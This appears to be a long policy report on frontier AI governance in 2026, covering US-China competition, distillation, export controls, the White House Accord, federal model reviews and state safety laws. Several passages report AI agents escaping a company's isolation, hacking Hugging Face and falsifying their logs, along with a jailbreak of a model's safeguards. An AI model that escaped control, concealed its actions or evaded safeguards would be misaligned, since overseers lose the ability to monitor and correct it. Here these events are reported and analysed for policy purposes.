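*Distillation* is a training method in which developers send a more capable model many questions or tasks, record its answers, and train another model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the dispute is about doing it to a competitor's model without permission. ChinaTalk reports that one campaign, attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, involved 151 million exchanges and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has denied that distillation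 explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Distillation is only one way to benefit from being second. A follower can also adopt the leader's proven methods, read its published research, hire people who know its techniques, steal its secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training material for much less. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding close behind another rider.

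If American companies produce fewer new models, Chinese companies have fewer to learn from and copy, so China's progress depends partly on America's. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, concludes that Chinese developers who can keep up by copying would not necessarily be able to take the lead if American progress slowed.

American companies have recently made copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data harvested from its models by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the measures last, a slowdown in the United States will do less to slow China, because China will be learning less from American models. But China will also lose much of the help that IFP estimates at 6.5 months, so the American lead should grow, and the United States could slow down more without losing it.

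Hiding a model's reasoning gives the least protection against copying in coding, because customers who write software with Claude can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a competitor can train on those steps. According to ChinaTalk, coding is where China has copied most and come closest to the United States. Hacking and the automation of AI research also depend on coding skill, so the average American lead may overstate the lead in the abilities that matter most for loss of control.

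### Limits on inputs and delayed releases

The ChinaTalk analysis considers two kinds of American restraint. In the first, companies accept limits on the inputs to development, such as computing power or the use of AI to automate research. The author expects the United States to lose much of its lead this way, but probably not all of it, because each step in capability requires several times as much computing power as the last.

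IFP's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of their lead American companies would lose by giving up computing power. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about 3.25 months of their lead. If they gave up three-quarters and China did not slow as well, they would lose 6.5 months, which is their entire present lead.

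In the second scenario, companies keep building but test their models for longer before releasing them. If copying American models speeds up Chinese developers by six months, and American companies delay each release by six months, Chinese developers get new models to learn from about six months later. The gap between the two countries' best models might hardly change, and could even widen. The American companies would lose revenue, though their customers would not necessarily move to Chinese suppliers.

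The author does not count delayed releases as pacing, because companies would keep improving their models internally. Delaying releases would therefore do little to prevent incidents like the one in July, although it is the restriction that least threatens the American lead. The author also cautions that nobody knows exactly what form a slowdown would take, and that different rules would have different drawbacks.

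### A worked example

Suppose, as an illustration, that the United States leads by 6.5 months of progress at its current pace, then slows to 75 percent of that pace for a year. It would make 9 months of progress that year instead of 12.

| China's pace during the year | China's progress | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 9 months | 6.5 months |
| 85%, because it has less to copy | 10.2 months | 5.3 months |
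| 100% | 12 months | 3.5 months |
| 130% | 15.6 months | None: China is 0.1 months ahead |

The United States keeps its lead even if China does not slow at all. But if China kept its full pace, it would draw level within the year if the true lead were three months or less, or if the United States slowed to below about 46 percent of its own full pace. A slowdown to 75 percent would use up the lead in 26 months. China could also speed up. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in a year, mostly because of AI. If Chinese companies automated their research while American companies held back, they would need a gain of only about 30 percent to draw level.

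By these figures, the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain is longer than the whole American lead. If China loses 15 points of speed for every 25 that the United States gives up, as in the second row, a one-year American delay would leave a lead of 1.7 months, and a two-year delay would put China 3.1 months ahead. The calculation may exaggerate China's chances of passing the United States, since China would have nothing left to copy once it caught up. Even so, Amodei's plan seems to need a longer lead or an agreement with China, and he asks for both.

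### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. The ChinAI newsletter accuses Anthropic of treating its beliefs about China as dogma. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts that the race will have a single winner, because the best model changes often. It notes that four of the six most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026. However, cheap models can be popular without being the most capable.

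Supporters of the race can reply that recursive self-improvement might turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one, in which case it would matter enormously which country was first. But the same process would make AI harder to control, and Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control a system powerful enough to make every other advantage irrelevant.

Bessent told CNBC in November that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best protection is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He also said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which the Hugging Face attack disproves. His main point stands despite this error, because defenders benefit from finding software flaws before attackers do, and with weaker models they would find fewer in time.

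Supporters of the fourth premise seldom make the comparison it requires. Suppose that racing lowers the chance of a Chinese lead from 30 to 10 percent but raises the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. Racing is the better choice only if a Chinese lead would be more than a tenth as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to bring worldwide dictatorship might accept those odds even if the catastrophe were extinction, but someone who expects a richer China with a stronger army probably would not.

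The race argument is much weaker against rules that barely slow development. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists several, including requirements to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test whether a model can hack critical infrastructure, and calls them "relatively cheap asks".

### China's response

On September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The day before, the Global Times had called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector" and said it was full of measures to contain China. The Commerce Ministry rejected American complaints about distillation, which it called a common practice, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

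The charge of containment accurately describes part of Amodei's plan, since he openly wants to keep China behind, but it is not a rebuttal of his warning about uncontrolled agents. It also points to a difficulty for any agreement, because a country that slows down while in second place may be accepting that position for good. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom the Global Times interviewed, did not believe in the slowdown at all. He said of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running".

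The Chinese government has its own reasons to worry about control of AI. Ruwitch quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who says that Chinese companies will follow their government's lead and that the government has an interest in safety. Chan says its "worst nightmare" would be an attack on a critical Chinese system with a Chinese AI model. Such an attack could result from deliberate misuse or from loss of control, and a government that feared either might restrain its own developers without the United States asking it to.

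But commercial pressure discourages Chinese AI companies from slowing down. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. There may soon be a better test of whether China would slow down. In *China's Mythos Moment*, ChinaTalk expects a Chinese laboratory to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos soon, and considers whether President Xi Jinping will require licenses for such models, lock them down or leave the companies alone.

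### The talks between Trump and Xi

Before Xi visited Washington in late September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi was more cautious, saying at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

Trump and Xi agreed on two modest measures. The White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, in which officials would exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November. Amodei welcomed the channel. If an agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese systems, a quick explanation could keep Beijing from mistaking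 an accident for an act of war. But the US government could explain an attack only if it knew about it, and OpenAI itself was slow to notice the July attack.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) summarises the Chinese state news agency's account, in which Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

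Trump did not explain what the guardrails were. The White House had not published an account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* examined its results. The rule Bessent described concerns the use of force, so both countries could follow it while developing AI as fast as they liked.

### Checking that both countries have slowed

A mutual slowdown would need limits that each country could check without trusting the other. The simplest would cap something measurable, such as the number of calculations in a training run or the size of a data center. Inspectors would then have to find the chips, which would be easier because only a few factories make advanced chips and the largest data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. But smuggling makes any count of chips less reliable. Mint reports an IFP estimate that smuggled chips provide about a fifth of China's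 computing power.

Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. They could examine records of the work, install monitoring devices or interview staff. Research is harder to monitor, because a small team can develop a better training method without leaving much trace, and that method lets a country get more from the chips it is allowed to use. To enforce Amodei's waiting period, inspectors would have to know which model had done which research. The United States and China would probably have to let each other's evaluators work inside their companies, and each government would suspect the visitors of spying.

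Rival powers have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty that banned their intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for years. However, AI models are harder to count than missiles because they can be copied onto a hard drive.

The checks would not have to be perfect. If the United States slowed to 75 percent of full speed and China secretly did not slow down, the American lead would shrink by a quarter of a month each month. After a year of undetected cheating, a 6.5-month lead would have shrunk by three months, and the United States would still be ahead. China has no such lead, so it would have reason to demand stricter inspections than the United States needed. The Continuations blog favours a coarse agreement that both countries can verify. It argues that an agreement would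 also give China time to reduce its dependence on exports and allow the United States to repair its energy policy.

### Export controls on both sides of the argument

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. Chinese companies then turned to renting computing power abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, requires licenses for certain foreign data centers that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power.

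Rented computing power makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply, according to IFP. If China lost all of it, the American advantage in computing power would rise from 16 times to about 21 times. At 3.25 months per doubling, that would add a little over a month to the American lead. Some companies would be hurt far more. A person familiar with Moonshot told VOA that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Kyle Chan expects limits on computing power to hurt mainly pretraining, while measures against distillation affect the later stages of training and so act sooner.

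In Amodei's view, export controls give American companies time to slow down. Officials who fear losing to China should have at least as much reason to support them, but the administration has been inconsistent. It agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a House committee voted 42 to 2 in January for a bill to require licenses for such exports, and that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, opposed it. In November Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its more powerful Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that some members of Congress want to put stricter limits into the annual defence bill. Anyone who opposes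 a slowdown because of China but supports selling it chips has to explain why the sales would not also shrink the American lead.

One answer is that the restrictions push China to do without American technology. Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, notes that Chinese customs blocked the H200 after Washington had approved it, and that Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its own Ascend 950PR chips in 2026. But China's chip industry still cannot supply enough computing power for training. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

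The controls also make an agreement harder to reach and to check. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Nvidia can now track the location of its chips, but that will not help inspectors find chips made by Huawei. Relief from the controls is probably the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in return for slowing down, but Amodei wants to keep the controls while negotiating with China.

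## The White House accord and federal oversight without new law

The dispute between the companies and the president first led to a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for slower progress, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence after a White House lunch. The Accord is one page long and creates no legal duties. Trump's administration had already gone further with individual companies. In June it forced Anthropic to switch off two models, and in August it introduced confidential reviews of other models before release.

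### The four layers

The signers promise "four layers of controls and audits". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces most of the text, in which each company undertakes to have:

1. *Internal controls*, which monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
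2. *An internal checking team*, which makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An external auditor or evaluator*, which independently assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work.
4. *An independent committee of its board of directors*, which receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

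Banks and public companies already use similar arrangements so that managers are not the only people assessing their own controls, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows what the layers might add. OpenAI's isolation and monitoring both failed, and the company took eight days to notice the break-in. A checking team or auditor that staged a similar escape could have discovered how slow the monitoring was. On the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A board committee could receive such warnings without relying on executives to pass them on. But the committee is only as independent as its members, and at Meta, Zuckerberg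 can choose the directors because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists executives who attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. It is odd that Microsoft did not sign, because Nadella had welcomed embedded evaluators, which go further than the auditors in the Accord.

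Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". It has no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and creates no certification system. But the signers agree that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That wording is vague enough for people who disagree about regulation to sign. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who opposes new regulation, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

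### What the Accord takes from Amodei's plan

| Amodei's September plan | The Accord | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders check that a company keeps its safety commitments | An outside auditor or evaluator checks that its controls work | Contained |
| They have employee-like access to systems and staff | No particular access | Weakened |
| They help assess alignment during training | The company monitors alignment, and outsiders assess the monitoring | Weakened |
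| They publish their main findings without the company's editorial control | They report to the company's board | Omitted |
| Frontier developers in democracies agree on common safety standards | Six American companies meet regularly to set standards and best practices | Weakened |
| Developers limit the rate of unchecked progress | Nothing | Omitted |
| Government grants a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks | Nothing | Omitted |
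| Regulation covers every American frontier developer | A law "may make sense" over time | Postponed |
| Democracies seek verifiable arrangements with authoritarian states, and keep export controls | Nothing | Omitted |

The Accord does not limit how fast companies develop more capable models. The promise to fix problems comes closest, because a company that took it seriously might delay a training run while it repaired its monitoring. But the signers set no deadline for repairs and did not agree to stop training in the meantime.

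The signers also declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This is close to the view of Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who had rejected a joint slowdown. Amodei had argued that competition makes it hard for a company to take that responsibility alone.

He did gain something from them in return. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside evaluators, and now Meta and Nvidia accepted some form of outside checking as well. The board committee is also an addition to Amodei's three steps. The value of the outside checks will depend on details the signers left open. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they did not agree on a common auditor or a single testing method.

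### The milestones of December 3

Administration officials met the six companies on December 3 to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement, which contains these milestones:

- By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put their internal controls in place.
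- By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by January 31, each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

The dates make it possible to check whether a company has acted, which the Accord alone did not. However, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with published accounting rules, but the AI industry has no equivalent rules. According to TNOnline's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança*, the companies stressed the need for audit standards and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The White House wording does not specify whether the six companies will share one minimum standard or each write their own.

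### The SI Force

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force that oversees how the companies carry out the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), leads it. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

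The SI Force first met on October 15 and has 120 days, so it will end around February 12, 2027, unless Trump extends it. That is 12 days after the Accord's last milestone, which leaves the SI Force little time to deal with a company that misses the date. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, lead a working group on the Accord. Kupor runs a committee on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson runs one on law enforcement and responsibility.

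Michael's committee, which covers reporting and response, has the task most relevant to loss of control. It has to work out how laboratories can give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues". (A *jailbreak* is a way around a model's safeguards.) Officials have had no regular way to learn about failures of models that companies use only internally. A reporting system would help, but companies can report only the failures they notice.

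The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Trump's task force has therefore requested a study of loss of control, which he had called a hoax a month before. Sacks, who thinks the alarm is exaggerated, co-chairs the council with Michael Kratsios and will lead the study.

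NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the first meeting included no discussion of new laws or rules. But Clayton has said the group will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* He told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, so the SI Force has no enforcement power of its own.

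### The June executive order

The administration's earlier measures dealt mainly with AI's ability to hack. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May, and executives had been invited to the ceremony, but he cancelled the signing after Musk, Zuckerberg, Sacks and others campaigned against the order overnight. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Trump said he did not want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China.

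An executive order of this kind rests on the president's authority over federal agencies, so its deadlines bind officials and not companies. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* summarises the main instructions. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair. Agencies had 60 days to design a classified test of how well models can hack. In the same period, they had to design a voluntary system in which developers give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before other partners. The attorney general was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

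The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The order also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory system of licensing, preclearance or permits.

The classified test measures capability, not alignment. An obedient model that was very good at hacking would cross the threshold, while a less skilled model that ignored its instructions might not. Anthony Aguirre welcomed the order in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) as "an important step in the right direction" but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

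### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing a voluntary order, the administration imposed a mandatory requirement on Anthropic. The company had just released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

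Lutnick cited two powers, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* describes. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department require a license for items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

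Nobody had used these powers in this way before. A customer abroad sends a prompt to Anthropic's computers and gets an answer back, but the model stays where it is. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, asks what counts as an export in that case, which nobody had settled by the time the ban ended.

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials about it. Anthropic called the method a "narrow potential jailbreak" and said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says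 officials never raised this concern with the company.

On June 26 Lutnick let certain American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he lifted the restrictions on both models. In return, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and on the release of future models, and report malicious activity. It also added a safeguard that blocks the behaviour Amazon had found. Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

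Michael Kratsios was probably referring to this episode in September when he said that a developer had taken down a model after receiving a letter from officials. He was right that the government can act quickly. But the letter was an order backed by the threat of prosecution, and its legal basis was foreigners' access to a model. An order on that basis would be a poor tool against an American company whose own agents escape from a test.

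Anthropic objected even though Amodei asked in the same month for the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. He wanted that power to be used after compulsory tests of models above a set threshold, but Lutnick named no test that Fable 5 had failed, so Anthropic could not know in advance how to comply.

### Federal review before release

The administration got a similar result from OpenAI without a formal order. In June the White House asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI complied. Gold (2026) reports in CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the company said such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman wrote that he supported extensive testing but did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers". The request would have been hard to refuse, since the government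 had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival.

On August 4 officials presented a more regular review process to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which accepted it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that developers may submit a model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies before release. The process is based on the June order, so a company may decline. The administration does not plan to publish the rules. They reportedly cover closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk, but a source told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition.

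The review appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most. According to Nolan, some observers think the omission could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. Others argue that it could hurt developers of open models, because customers may prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

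During the review, the model reportedly stays in a high-security environment, and the company's own employees have limited access to it. This resembles Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement, because staff might be unable to use the model freely to build its successor for up to 30 days, longer than Anthropic's own 14-day wait. But officials asked for models that are nearly ready for release, and by then a company may have used a model internally for months. A company that never plans to release a model has no reason to submit it.

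People who agree on little else object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable rules, says a safety rulebook does not work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes AI regulation, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who is sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public.

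### The FTC's subpoenas

Unlike the officials who review models under the August rules, the FTC can compel companies to hand over evidence. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The investigation had begun that summer, and the FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

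The agency is using its power under the Federal Trade Commission Act to act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. These rules are easy to apply to a company that advertises safeguards it does not have. They are harder to apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents harmed another business and not OpenAI's own customers.

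This law may give the Accord some force. If a signer told customers that an outside auditor checked its models but had not hired one, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. For a first violation, the agency usually obtains an order about future conduct, and the company risks fines if it breaks that order.

The subpoenas do not establish that either company broke the law, but Anthropic has said the probe could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models. The probe could also make companies less open with the SI Force. Ferguson runs both the FTC and the task force's law enforcement committee, so a company that volunteers information about an incident may be giving it to the official investigating that company.

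### Whether the companies can regulate themselves

The first argument for self-regulation is that developers know their own systems better than officials do. Detailed technical rules from officials could also be out of date within months. Independent audits avoid this problem because an auditor can test whatever controls a company currently uses. The voluntary agreement was also quick to reach, with Trump getting six signatures in less than three weeks, including those of executives who oppose new laws.

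Critics of the Accord can point to the voluntary commitments that Biden's White House collected in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was 53 percent overall and 17 percent on protecting model weights from theft. A company that kept a promise without disclosing it would have lost points, so the true record may be better. The Accord also has outside auditors and, since December, deadlines. But *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that models have become much more powerful since 2023, so a broken promise could now do more damage.

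The chemical industry has tested voluntary rules for longer. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a voluntary safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than comparable companies outside it. Careless companies could join to help their reputation, because the programme did not punish members that ignored the rules. It also did not require outside audits at the time, so the Accord is stronger in that respect.

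Clayton prefers a comparison with finance, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. The SEC's history is less encouraging than he implies. In 2004 it began a voluntary supervision programme that let the largest investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. By late September 2008 all five banks in the programme had collapsed, agreed to a sale or converted into ordinary bank holding companies. The crisis had many causes, but Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work" and ended the programme.

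Self-regulation has worked better in American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the institute criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 federal regulators shut the plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. The institute then took its criticism to the owner's board, and the company's top executives left.

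The nuclear industry's inspectors understood the plants, but they needed a regulator that could close them. The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that the US government can fill the regulator's role for AI, at least when foreigners have access to a model. However, nuclear operators could read the safety rules that regulators enforced, while AI companies have had to guess what would bring another letter like Lutnick's. A company has less reason to change its behaviour if it cannot tell what will lead to a ban.

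## State laws and bills in Congress

In late 2026 the federal government's control over frontier models rested on a voluntary accord, unpublished review rules and an improvised use of export law. A statute would set out companies' obligations in advance and would also bind companies that had not volunteered. By early December California, New York and Illinois each had a law on frontier AI safety. Congress had passed none, but its members had drafted several bills.

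### Disclosure, audit, permission and pace

These laws and bills differ most in what they control. A disclosure rule requires a developer to publish or report information but doesn't restrict what it trains or releases. An audit rule has outsiders check what the developer reports. A permission rule requires officials to approve a model before release, or lets them block it. A pace rule limits how fast a developer makes its models more capable, including models it never releases.

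| What the rule controls | Laws already passed | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Utah's HB 286 |
| Outside audit | Illinois's SB 315, from 2028 | FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft bill |
| Permission to release | None | MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of 2025 |
| Pace of development | None | SAFE AI Act, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Human Control Over AI Act, California's November plan |

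The developers say that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them, and that competition keeps any one company from slowing down much. Only a rule limiting the pace of development addresses this problem directly. A company can still race if it only has to disclose its risks, or if it needs permission to release a model but not to improve it in-house. A pace rule would be hard to enforce without the other kinds of rules, though, because officials can't tell whether a company is obeying the limit unless it reports its work and someone checks the reports.

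### What the three states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI systems. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

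A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation equals 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the heaviest duties.

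New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its fines reached $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder law, similar to California's, that dropped the release ban but kept the disclosure requirements.

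Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and has similar disclosure rules. It requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

The states settled on disclosure partly because stricter bills had failed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed state legislators' shift in focus from liability toward transparency to the controversy over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

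SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, though it is unclear whether the attack counted as a critical safety incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state definitions mostly require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. They also cover a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. Nobody was hurt in July, but some of the agents had falsified their logs, which might qualify. A reporting deadline would have changed little, because OpenAI told the public two days after it noticed the attack. OpenAI took longer than that to notice the attack, and an audit might have shortened that delay.

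### California's plan for a pace rule

In November 2026 Newsom recommended much stronger rules to the legislature, which returns on December 7. Wiblin lists the main ones in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The state could order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. Independent evaluators would oversee every major AI company continuously, and companies would have to build off switches that their own models could not disable. California could also cap the computing power a company uses to have AI do AI research.

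The cap would limit recursive self-improvement more tightly than Dario Amodei's waiting period because it would cover all of a company's models. Under the waiting period, older models can continue the research while the newest one waits. The cap would be harder to enforce, because a company would have to separate the computing power its models use for research from the power they use for ordinary programming, and an inspector would have to check the division.

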